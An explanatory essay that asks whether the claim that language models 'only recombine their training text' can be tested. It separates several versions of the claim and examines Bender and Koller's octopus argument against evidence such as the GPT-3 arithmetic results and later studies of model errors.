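# Can the claim that language models only recombine their training text be tested?

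## The claim, and what could count against it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Most are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since these models began to write fluent prose, critics have argued that they only recombine their training text. These critics often call them "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

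The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Much of the paper deals with other matters, such as biased and undocumented training data. The sentence that made it famous, late in the paper, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to ...". Bender told Tech Brew (2021) more plainly that the system reproduces patterns from its training data when people use it.

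The sentence combines a description of a mechanism with a denial of meaning. Somebody could in principle check the description, but it is much less clear how to check the denial. Separating the two requires some idea of how a model gets from its training text to its output.

### From training text to output

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model processes a prompt such as "The cat sat on the". The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that at first carries information about that token alone. The embeddings pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates a token's embedding with information from the tokens before it,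 so the embedding for "sat" may encode that "cat" was the subject. The model uses the final embedding to compute a probability for every token that could come next, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark".

Gomes and Shyam (2024) express the same thing in symbols in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. The model estimates P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the n-th token given all the tokens before it. Training reduces a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Goldstein and Levinstein use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as their example, where "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" is followed by "way". If the model gave "way" a probability of 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6, and at a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. Gradient descent lowers the penalty across the whole text by making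 small, repeated adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it transforms the embeddings.

A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text well but is not especially useful in conversation. Post-training is all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or other programs rate them, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more likely.

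To generate text, software uses the model's probabilities to select a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Selecting tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called sampling, and it is one source of the word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot". The software can instead take the most probable token every time, but that choice has little bearing on whether the model is a parrot.

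After pretraining, a language model no longer has its training text. It has parameters, which may let it reproduce some passages word for word, but it doesn't look up the text when it answers. The claim that it only recombines the text must therefore mean that its parameters encode items of some kind from the text, and that its output consists of those items joined together. What could count against the claim depends on what those items are.

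The term "training text" is also less definite than it looks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns partly from its own attempts, which no person wrote. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses this point to criticize how people now use the phrase "stochastic parrot", which originally described models trained only to predict the next token, when fine-tuning was still at an early stage. A critic can answer that rewards only make some of the base model's existing habits more frequent. That may be true, but it is a further empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

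### Five versions of the claim

If the items are passages, the claim becomes the copying claim, that a model's output consists of stored passages joined together. Long stretches of sensible output that occur nowhere in the training text would contradict it. The claim also has to set a minimum passage length, because if one word is enough, every English sentence is a string of stored passages. With a realistic minimum, new sequences are easy to produce. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different sequences of five tokens, while a text of 570 gigabytes, the least that Bender, Gebru and colleagues report for OpenAI's GPT-3, can contain fewer than 6 × 10¹¹. Nearly all the possible sequences are gibberish, but the gap is enormous. Few people defend the strict copying claim. One of the four people who wrote the 2021 paper has since explained that developers do not design language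 models for verbatim playback, and that the models parrot smaller spans of text.

If the recombined spans are shorter, the claim becomes the word-statistics claim, which explains output by how often short word sequences occur in the training text. Older language models worked by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Bender, Gebru and colleagues note that these models predicted each word from a short run of preceding words, usually five or fewer, while Transformers, the architecture of current language models, take in far more context. If the word-statistics claim is true, a model should not reliably give correct answers that the counts cannot explain. For example, two questions could be made of the same short sequences, all equally common in the training text, but have different answers because of how the sequences fit together over a whole paragraph. A model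 that reliably gets both right is using something besides the counts.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks that resemble made-up languages to test a broader, related claim, the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis". This hypothesis holds that token co-occurrence, surface-level syntactic patterns "and similar symbolic patterns" ultimately explain what models do. The last item makes the hypothesis hard to test, because until someone specifies which patterns count as similar, a defender can add whatever pattern would explain a model's latest success.

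According to the retrieval claim, a model solves a problem, however it is worded, only if close matches were in its training data. The model would then work like a huge lookup table with some tolerance for rephrasing. Correct solutions to problems without a close match would count against the claim if there were too many to be luck. Applying this test requires defining "close" and knowing what the training data contained, and outsiders often cannot know that. Bender, Gebru and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3's training data was not openly available. Without access to the data, it is also hard to rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. The retrieval claim still makes a definite prediction, that models will score high on contaminated tests and poorly on clean ones.

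A critic who holds the known-ideas claim concedes much more. On this view, a model may combine learned methods in ways nobody has tried and solve problems unlike any in its data, but it cannot produce a new method or idea. Only a new method would count against this claim, however many problems the model solves with standard techniques. Someone therefore has to search the earlier literature and judge whether a method is new or just a routine combination of known steps, and specialists can disagree about that in good faith.

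These four versions differ in how much they rule out. A single original paragraph counts against only the copying claim. A new method, if it holds up, counts against all four, because a model that could only combine passages, counts or stored solutions would not have found one.

The no-meaning claim, that a model lacks understanding whatever it outputs, differs from the others because no output could count against it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that a language model's text rests on an intention to communicate, on "any model of the world" or on any idea of what the reader is thinking. They argue that it could not, because nothing in the training data consisted of sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument depends on how the model was trained, which stays the same however good its text is.

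But the 2021 paper also contains an argument from evidence. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, had scored well on tests of language understanding, and the paper cites work in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions to show that no understanding was involved. If a drop in scores after the cues are removed is evidence that a model does not understand, steady scores must be some evidence that it does. The part of the claim about "any model of the world" can also be tested. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how researchers look for internal states that carry information about a situation, then change those states and see whether the output changes to match. Evidence could therefore count against parts of the no-meaning claim, but not against the insistence that understanding would be absent whatever such tests found.

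One can also keep the no-meaning claim and give up the rest, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) more or less does. According to the paper, a model can learn reasoning as a behaviour by imitating successful reasoners and refining the imitation, without necessarily understanding the concepts it reasons with. The paper concludes that such a model is therefore no longer a mere stochastic parrot.

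### A taxonomy of seven parrots

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, divides the subject differently. It separates seven claims that go by the same name and gives a verdict on each.

| Claim | Content | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models are Markov chains over tokens, with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next | Dead |
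| Optimization-artifact | Apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | The internal process is of the wrong type to be reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | Models cannot genuinely update beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | Models have no genuine goals | Ill |
| Social normative | Models have no accountability or social role | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | Some non-computational ingredient is missing | Unkillable |

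According to the post, no evidence can count against the last two claims. The spiritual claim makes reasoning depend on consciousness, a soul or something else that a computer lacks by definition, so a display of ability is irrelevant. (The post adds that serious critics do not hold this view.) On the social normative claim, reasoning is partly giving reasons to other people and answering for them. Society can refuse that role to a system that reasons flawlessly, so the claim concerns the system's standing and does not settle what it can do. Two more claims can also become irrefutable. This happens to the unreasoning claim when someone says that models do not reason but accepts no test of whether the required process is present, and to the teleological claim when its holder declares that whatever goals a model has do not count. The post calls the optimization-artifact claim the most clearly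 falsifiable of the seven, because it predicts that performance will collapse on unfamiliar material.

The verdicts are one writer's, and the post supports them with argument and links but no new data. The first verdict is the weakest. It takes the 2021 sentence to describe Markov chains. A commenter objects that Bender and her colleagues plainly knew that Transformers differ from n-gram models, and were making the weaker claim that a model that has only been pretrained predicts how likely a token is given its context. The commenter thinks this weaker claim is correct but no longer applies after post-training. Also, any model that computes the next token from a window of limited length is, strictly speaking, a Markov chain whose states are entire windows, so the label alone doesn't rule out any such model. It does so only with the added condition that the probabilities come from counts of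 short sequences, which is the word-statistics claim. The commenter would also add an eighth parrot to the post's list, the complaint that a model's words have no connection to things in the physical world. The copying and known-ideas claims have no clear counterpart in the list either.

The post is most persuasive on how people use the argument in practice. People who mean quite different things can all agree that models are stochastic parrots, and a critic who loses on one version can switch to another without saying so. Bender stated in 2026 that the phrase is not a hypothesis, so anyone who wants to use it as one has to specify what it claims.

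### Predictions and excuses

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if it rules something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so it is falsifiable. One black swan is enough to refute it, though no number of white ones can prove it. A falsifiable claim may still be true, and Popper did not think that unfalsifiable claims were nonsense. The no-meaning claim in its purest form, which treats a model's output as irrelevant, may be sound philosophy. But a person who holds it in that form cannot then cite a model's invented references or botched sums as support.

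Popper's scheme is too simple because a claim seldom yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions. When the prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether the claim or one of the assumptions is wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem noticed this problem in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine generalised it in 1951. For example, the retrieval claim that models solve only what has a close match in the data implies nothing about a particular exam unless we also assume that the exam has no close match in the data. If a model passes the exam, critics can drop that assumption and keep the claim. Similarly, when a model fails, enthusiasts can blame the wording of the prompt or the settings and go on believing that the model has the ability.

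Such moves are sometimes right. In the 1840s, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown one would have to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

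Imre Lakatos built a theory of scientific progress around this difference in a 1970 essay. Scientists protect the core of a research programme by revising the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if its revisions predict something new and at least some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only reconcile the core with results already known. In the case of the exam, "the questions must have leaked" is a respectable reply if the critic also says what else should then be true. For instance, scores should fall when someone changes the names and numbers, or a model whose training ended before the exam existed should fail it. The reply is degenerating if the critic only suggests a leak after every success and predicts nothing from it.

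### How far a result should move anyone

Every test of a hypothesis also relies on auxiliary assumptions, so one result rarely refutes the hypothesis outright. The result can still make the hypothesis more or less probable relative to a rival, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. This ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

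Suppose a model has a 5% chance of passing a certain test if the retrieval claim is true, and a 60% chance if the rival view is true, that the model has learned a general method. A pass multiplies the odds for the rival view by 0.60/0.05, which is 12. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 for the rival view (a probability of 20%) ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. A fail is less informative. It multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, about 0.42, which lowers the same person's probability from 20% to just under 10%.

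The same arithmetic shows how much possible leaks of the questions into the training text weaken the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the questions leaked, and that on leaked questions a model would pass 90% of the time on either view. The chance of a pass is then about 31% under the retrieval claim and 69% under its rival. The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to about 2.3, so a pass is much weaker evidence against the retrieval claim. A critic can fairly make this allowance before the test, but adding it after a pass changes the prediction to fit the result. The pure no-meaning claim makes every score exactly as probable as its rival does, so the ratio is always 1 and no test of output can count for or against it.

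These probabilities are all hard to estimate, and two people may well disagree about the 5%, but they would at least be disagreeing about a number relevant to the outcome.

### "It only predicts the next word"

A base language model only predicts the next word, but this doesn't imply any limit on what the model can do. Many people nevertheless think it establishes the parrot claim without a test.

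The reason is a piece of elementary probability. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Any source of text can be described by next-word probabilities, whatever goes on inside it. A mathematician typing out a proof has them, in the sense that a perfect observer could write them down. To predict her next word well, a system might need to work out where the proof is going. Calling a model a next-word predictor doesn't describe its limits, which come from its size, its training and the amount of computation it does for each token.

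Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. The same reasoning would imply that nobody plays chess, because brain cells only exchange chemical signals. They see the fallacy as a symptom of a wider habit of making sweeping in-principle claims that no evidence could disconfirm.

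People draw opposite conclusions from the description of language models as next-token predictors. Grzankowski (2024) argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that the phrase understates what the models are, because next-token prediction alone leaves straightforward questions about their behaviour unanswered. He quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who accepts the description and finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before. Gomes and Shyam treat next-token prediction as a way of acquiring a language, which implies nothing about how the learner will use it. They add that the known scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data, are a poor guide to its results on reasoning tests. If we can infer so little about a model's ability from its measured prediction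 error, we can infer even less from the mere fact that it predicts tokens. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes only that nobody knows which advanced capabilities this kind of training can or cannot produce.

A critic can repair the argument by adding a premise that rules out some possible results. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are not sceptics about models' internal representations, suggest one such premise, that training rewards plausible or pleasing continuations and puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. A critic might then predict errors wherever the plausible answer and the true one differ. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) contains a more technical example. During training a model always sees the correct text so far, but in use it has to build on its own output. The paper distinguishes these two situations, identifies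 planning as an ability that may suffer, and attributes the failures it reports to next-token prediction itself, not to the Transformer architecture. This claim could turn out to be wrong, because a model with the same training might plan well.

### People recombine too

An old objection to all these claims is that humans also learn from what others have said, and much of what they produce consists of familiar parts in a new order. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this point in December 2022 when he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues more carefully that if competence does not count because an optimization process produced it, then human competence is also in doubt, since evolution and individual development produced it.

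The objection can be made precise using the three kinds of creativity that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image or a good analogy does. Exploratory creativity means finding possibilities that nobody had noticed within an established style or set of rules, as when a chess player finds a new idea in an old opening. Transformational creativity means changing the rules themselves, which allows ideas that could not have arisen before. Boden's examples include August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring, made when chemists thought of such molecules as open strings. She also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

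By this scheme, "only recombines" might mean that models are capable only of combinational creativity, or that they can explore but not transform. The second reading is close to the known-ideas claim. On either reading, most human work would also count as recombination, because transformations are rare and most people, including professional scientists, never produce one. Models and people could still differ despite this objection. A critic may be right that people occasionally transform and models never do, that people need far fewer examples, or that people still perform well on unfamiliar problems where models fail.

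The claim that language models only recombine their training text cannot be tested until the critic says what a system that did more would do differently, and on which tasks. The comparison also has to include people working on the same problems under similar conditions. If people and models fail on the same items for similar reasons, those failures do not distinguish models from people, even if "recombination" fairly describes both.

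## The octopus argument and the sum "three plus five"

A year before the stochastic parrots paper, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a more careful case about what language models cannot do, and included some predictions. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) The argument came out of a long Twitter dispute in 2018 that started with a blog post and a response to it, as *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) recounts. The paper won an award at the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and people have argued about it ever since.

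### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use e to evoke i. They define understanding as working out i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window where the speaker and listener are.

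Bender and Koller also use a relation C, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every context. A listener uses C to find the conventional meaning, then guesses the intent from knowledge of the situation and the speaker. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". Knowing that Napoleon was an emperor isn't enough to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat.

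Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, and Bender and Koller conclude that it does not carry enough signal for a system to learn either M or C. Much of this follows from the definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding means linking forms to intents, a system that deals with forms alone fails to understand by definition. But the definition doesn't settle whether the signal is sufficient, because one side of a relation can carry a lot of information about the other. Bender and Koller use thought experiments to argue that the text doesn't carry enough.

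### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Will A notice?

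Bender and Koller think O could get through small talk. The two islanders spend many evenings "exchanging trivial notes about their daily lives", and such messages are mainly social, so a coherent reply is enough.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But O may have noticed that "coconut" appears in the same contexts as "mango", and that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that this is because she supplies the meaning herself, by assuming that whoever writes English sentences intends something by them.

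Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller argue that O would fail here because the task requires mapping words accurately onto real things, as well as reasoning and creative thinking.

The octopus has to learn a language and also give useful advice, so Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but sees no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It then has to run a program and give the correct result. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are ridiculously unfair, and argue that this is because of what the training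 data lacks.

### A claim about learning and a claim about behaviour

The paper's central claim is that form alone cannot teach meaning. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts this claim under some common definitions of meaning, but points out that by itself it implies nothing about performance on tasks that take place entirely in text. A translation program could have a rich internal model of the world and use it to interpret every sentence, but if it had built that model from text alone, it would still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. No output could therefore count against the no-meaning claim in its pure form. Bowman complains that later papers cited the argument as if it had shown how particular models perform.

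Bender and Koller also claim that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that O's use of language will eventually diverge from that of a speaker who can connect words to the world. This claim about behaviour goes further than the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules from books. He assumed that the answers could be perfect and denied only that anybody in the room understood them. Bender and Koller deny that a system that had to learn from form alone could keep giving such answers.

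Their reason is that people constantly have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a finite rule can produce infinitely many correct answers, as the rule for long addition does, and O might learn such rules from the messages. Ruling this out requires a separate argument that such rules can never be learned from text.

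The word "sufficiently" also makes the claim hard to test, because whenever a model passes, a defender can reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Bender and Koller allow a similar reply when they discuss translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they add that accurate translation might not require understanding. Either reply could be right, but if both are available, no translation result can count against the claim. Elsewhere in the paper they are less guarded and name specific tasks.

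### What GPT-2 did with the bear and the sum

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year, on the bear example. They typed a plea for help from someone facing a bear with only sticks, and GPT-2 produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist the same question, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, he tells Robinson to place the sticks over his head, saying that this will stop his heart and take away his fear. Bender and Koller comment that GPT-2 has learned which words go with bears and sticks, and suggest that its advice is useless because it has not learned what the words mean. By that reasoning, useful advice from a similar system would be some evidence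 that the system had learned what they mean.

The paper's clearest prediction is in Appendix B. Bender and Koller treat arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret language. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and again printed five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They conclude that GPT-2 cannot yet solve the problem, and they argue that the same is true of "any pure LM". The paper defines a language model (LM) as any system trained only to predict strings.

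Five samples are weak evidence about GPT-2. If the model had given "eight" a probability of 30%, which might make it the most likely single answer, all five random continuations would still miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The samples also came from a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest GPT-2. But the prediction about "any pure LM" doesn't depend on these samples, and a single counterexample would refute it.

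### The fate of the arithmetic prediction

OpenAI published the counterexample at the end of May 2020, about five weeks before the conference began, in its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown and colleagues. GPT-3 had only been pretrained on text, so it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, and it had no calculator. Brown and colleagues gave it arithmetic problems written in words and figures, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

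| Task | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | 1% | 9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 20% | 29% |

The column without examples matters because Bender and Koller suggest that a prompt which spells out what is wanted may give a model more than pure form. GPT-3 got most two-digit sums right without examples, while always guessing the most common answer would score about 1%.

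Taken literally, then, the prediction about "any pure LM" was false. How much this tells us about the wider claim depends on how GPT-3 got its answers. There are only a hundred ways to add two single digits, and "three plus five equals eight" must occur many times in any large sample of the web. A model that had simply memorised the phrase would refute Appendix B and leave the copying claim untouched. (It is odd that Bender and Koller predicted failure on a sum that even a parrot could learn.)

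Three-digit sums are more informative, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions, each written in two common ways, and found 17. Copying those sums could account for less than 1% of the test, while the model got 80% right. The search would have missed sums laid out in tables or worded differently. Brown and colleagues also found that, in its wrong answers, the model often failed to carry a one, a calculating error that looking up stored answers would be unlikely to produce.

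A defender of the paper could also reply that written sums may be more than form, because they pair problems with correct answers. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the expected result. They grant that a model could learn some of the meaning of Java from unit tests, but say that a human developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. Nobody equipped GPT-3 to recognise sums. If written sums still count as a connection to arithmetic, ordinary text is full of such connections and no real language model is "pure". If they don't count, the prediction failed. Either way, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to be incapable of arithmetic.

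Models are still bad at long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of equal length and write just the answer. They used 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model without a tool for running code, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. All these models had been through post-training, so they are not pure language models, and newer ones have replaced them, but the kinds of mistake they made are still informative.

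Two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One was misalignment, where the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted a few places. The other was an error on a "close carry", a column that sums to 9 or 10, where the model carried a one from a 9 or failed to carry it from a 10. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors mostly looked like independent random errors. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding two random 50-digit numbers involves about ten close carries, so a 2% error rate on each would make almost one sum in five wrong.

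Misalignment comes from how GPT-5's software splits long numbers. It cuts them into groups of three digits starting from the left, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no model can have stored the answers to more than a tiny fraction of them. When a model gets such a sum right, it is calculating somehow, and the retrieval claim fails for addition. But these models sometimes did better on some longer numbers than on shorter ones, which would not happen if they had fully mastered long addition. They seem to have learned an unreliable procedure, which is more than Bender and Koller allowed in their appendix but less than many enthusiasts claim.

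### Running programs and looking at photographs

Models improved more slowly on the Java case. Austin and colleagues at Google reported in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) that even their best models generally could not predict a program's output for a given input. Three years later, Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, to test this ability. Code Llama 34B, a base model from Meta, predicted 46% of the outputs correctly. GPT-4, a post-trained model that wrote out its steps first, reached 81%. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the base version of its V3 model got about 70%.

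These scores do not refute the Java thought experiment as Bender and Koller wrote it, because real training data contains manuals, tutorials, unit tests and records of people running code. To test it, someone would have to remove all of that, and a model might well fail. That failure would show that a learner needs some evidence of what programs do, but not that text lacks such evidence, since the experimenter would have had to take it out.

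The photograph case is more open. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work in which researchers map the numerical representations of words in text-trained models onto those in vision models, and can then find the right visual concept from the word alone. The paper presents this as evidence against the octopus argument. The work suggests that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world, so that the words "dog", "wolf" and "kennel" are related to each other roughly as their pictures are. But a researcher who uses matched pairs of words and pictures to find the mapping is supplying the link that Bender and Koller left out. The mapping would meet their conditions only if it were found without any such pairs.

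### Whether the octopus was ever a test

Readers disagree about whether anything could have refuted the octopus story, and much depends on what "trivial notes" covers. If O has seen only gossip about island life, it's plausible that O could not discuss catapults, but a person who had heard only small talk would struggle too. On that reading, the story has little to do with language models, which also train on engineering manuals and camping guides.

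On another reading, small talk is only one of the things A and B discuss. The text supports this reading, since A has already written to B about ropes, nails and mangoes. Bender and Koller also insist that O may listen for as long as he likes and that the amount of text makes no difference. In 2019 they used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on text from millions of web pages, as a stand-in for O, so they cannot fairly object that later models were trained on too much text.

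The bear is a poor test for a different reason. Bender and Koller never say what a good answer would be. The usual advice in North America is to fight back against a black bear and to play dead if a brown bear attacks in self-defence, so the right use of a stick depends on the species. When the species is specified, current chatbots give the standard advice. Even then, the result is hard to interpret, partly because the advice is widely available on the web. Most chatbots have also had post-training, and many have learned from images, while Bender and Koller say explicitly that their argument doesn't cover systems trained on more than predicting text.

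The catapult would make a better test. A has just invented it, so no earlier message describes it, and B's suggestions for improving it would have to fit the design. Researchers could give the plans for a new device to a base model trained only on text, and ask engineers to compare its suggestions with those of people who had read the same plans. The engineers would rate a reply like "Cool idea, great job!" below the people's suggestions, and a model that did as well as the people would falsify the claim about behaviour. A defender could still say that the model doesn't know what a coconut is, but only by going back to the definition of meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a 2021 reply to such critiques, argues that they all end up in this position, and that it amounts to dualism. It also argues that people store their experience and knowledge in language, so a system that learns from language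 is learning about the world.

### What can be learned from text alone

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) replaced the octopus with a mathematical problem. They asked whether a learner could work out the meaning of a language if it could check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. They call such a check an assertion, after the statements in unit tests that declare two things equal. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that always shows whether any two are equivalent. Unlike Bender and Koller's standard, this one doesn't involve intents.

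Whether the learner can succeed depends on the language. It can in what Merrill and colleagues call a strongly transparent language, where an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2 + 6" always equals 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the target expression, and stops at the first match. The position of that string in the list is the target's representation. "4" and "2 + 2" lead to the same position, so the learner treats them as equivalent.

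Most languages let an expression change its value with the context, as variables do in programs and pronouns do in English. For such languages, Merrill and colleagues construct a case in which every learner fails. Each program prints whether some number n is smaller than a constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner isn't told the value of M. Suppose it asks about n = 1, 10 and 1,000 and is told each time that n is smaller. M could be infinity or 1,001, and these give different results for n = 5,000. However many such answers the learner gets, some finite M fits them all but gives a different result from infinity for larger n.

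This proves that assertions do not always contain enough information, which supports Bender and Koller. But the result applies only to a learner that has to fix its representation before it knows which n matters, and cannot ask again. With one more question, about the actual n, it would get the right answer. A person limited to the same questions would also fail, though somebody who could look up M would not. Merrill and colleagues say they make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code.

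The proof also requires a learner that is right whatever M is. Scientists can't meet that standard either, since many theories fit any finite set of observations. They manage by preferring simple ones. Guerzhoy (2024) builds his reply on this point in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on how to teach the debate to students. Astronomers long watched lights in the sky that they could not touch or influence, much as O listens to the cable. They proposed many wrong theories, including systems of circles upon circles with the Earth at the centre, before arriving at a better one. The octopus could likewise consider all the worlds that would explain the messages and settle on the simplest.

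Guerzhoy thinks that Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic because they did not allow for a learner with built-in preferences of this kind. He takes the success of language models at addition to show that nobody yet understands what barriers, if any, there are to learning about the world from text. He cites experiments by Lee and colleagues (2023), who trained small networks from scratch on written sums and found that the networks learned to add by predicting the next token. His explanation works well for addition, since the rule for adding is far shorter than a list of sums.

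The argument is less convincing for coconuts. From the simplest theory that fits the messages, O might learn that coconuts are round, grow on trees and fly well from a catapult, and still have no way to pick one out from a row of objects. Simplicity can also mislead. Guerzhoy himself notes that Copernicus's first models, with the Sun at the centre, predicted the data less well than the best Earth-centred ones. He concludes only that learning science from the cable is not impossible in principle, or at least that we have no clear reason to think it is. Merrill and colleagues' proof is compatible with that, because it concerns guaranteed success in every possible world and Guerzhoy is interested only in likely success in this one.

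### Description or hypothesis

Bender does not accept that events have refuted her. In a May 2026 essay, she writes that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis. She therefore argues that nobody has disproved it and that calling it unfalsifiable is not an objection. She calls output that looks new a "remix".

This point has some merit. Experiments test predictions, and a phrase that describes how a machine works need not predict how well it will perform. A base model learns by predicting text, and it still predicts text however good its answers become. The 2021 paper also used the phrase partly as a warning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes a passage from it saying that fluent output is risky "precisely because humans are prepared to interpret strings" as somebody's meaning. That warning makes sense even if the models are very capable,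 and perhaps makes more sense in that case.

The claim that a model haphazardly stitches together sequences it has observed describes what happens inside the model, so researchers can look there to check it. If they find that the model adds numbers by a procedure that works for sums nobody has written down, the description is a bad one for addition. "Remix", like the copying claim, means little until someone specifies how large the reused pieces are.

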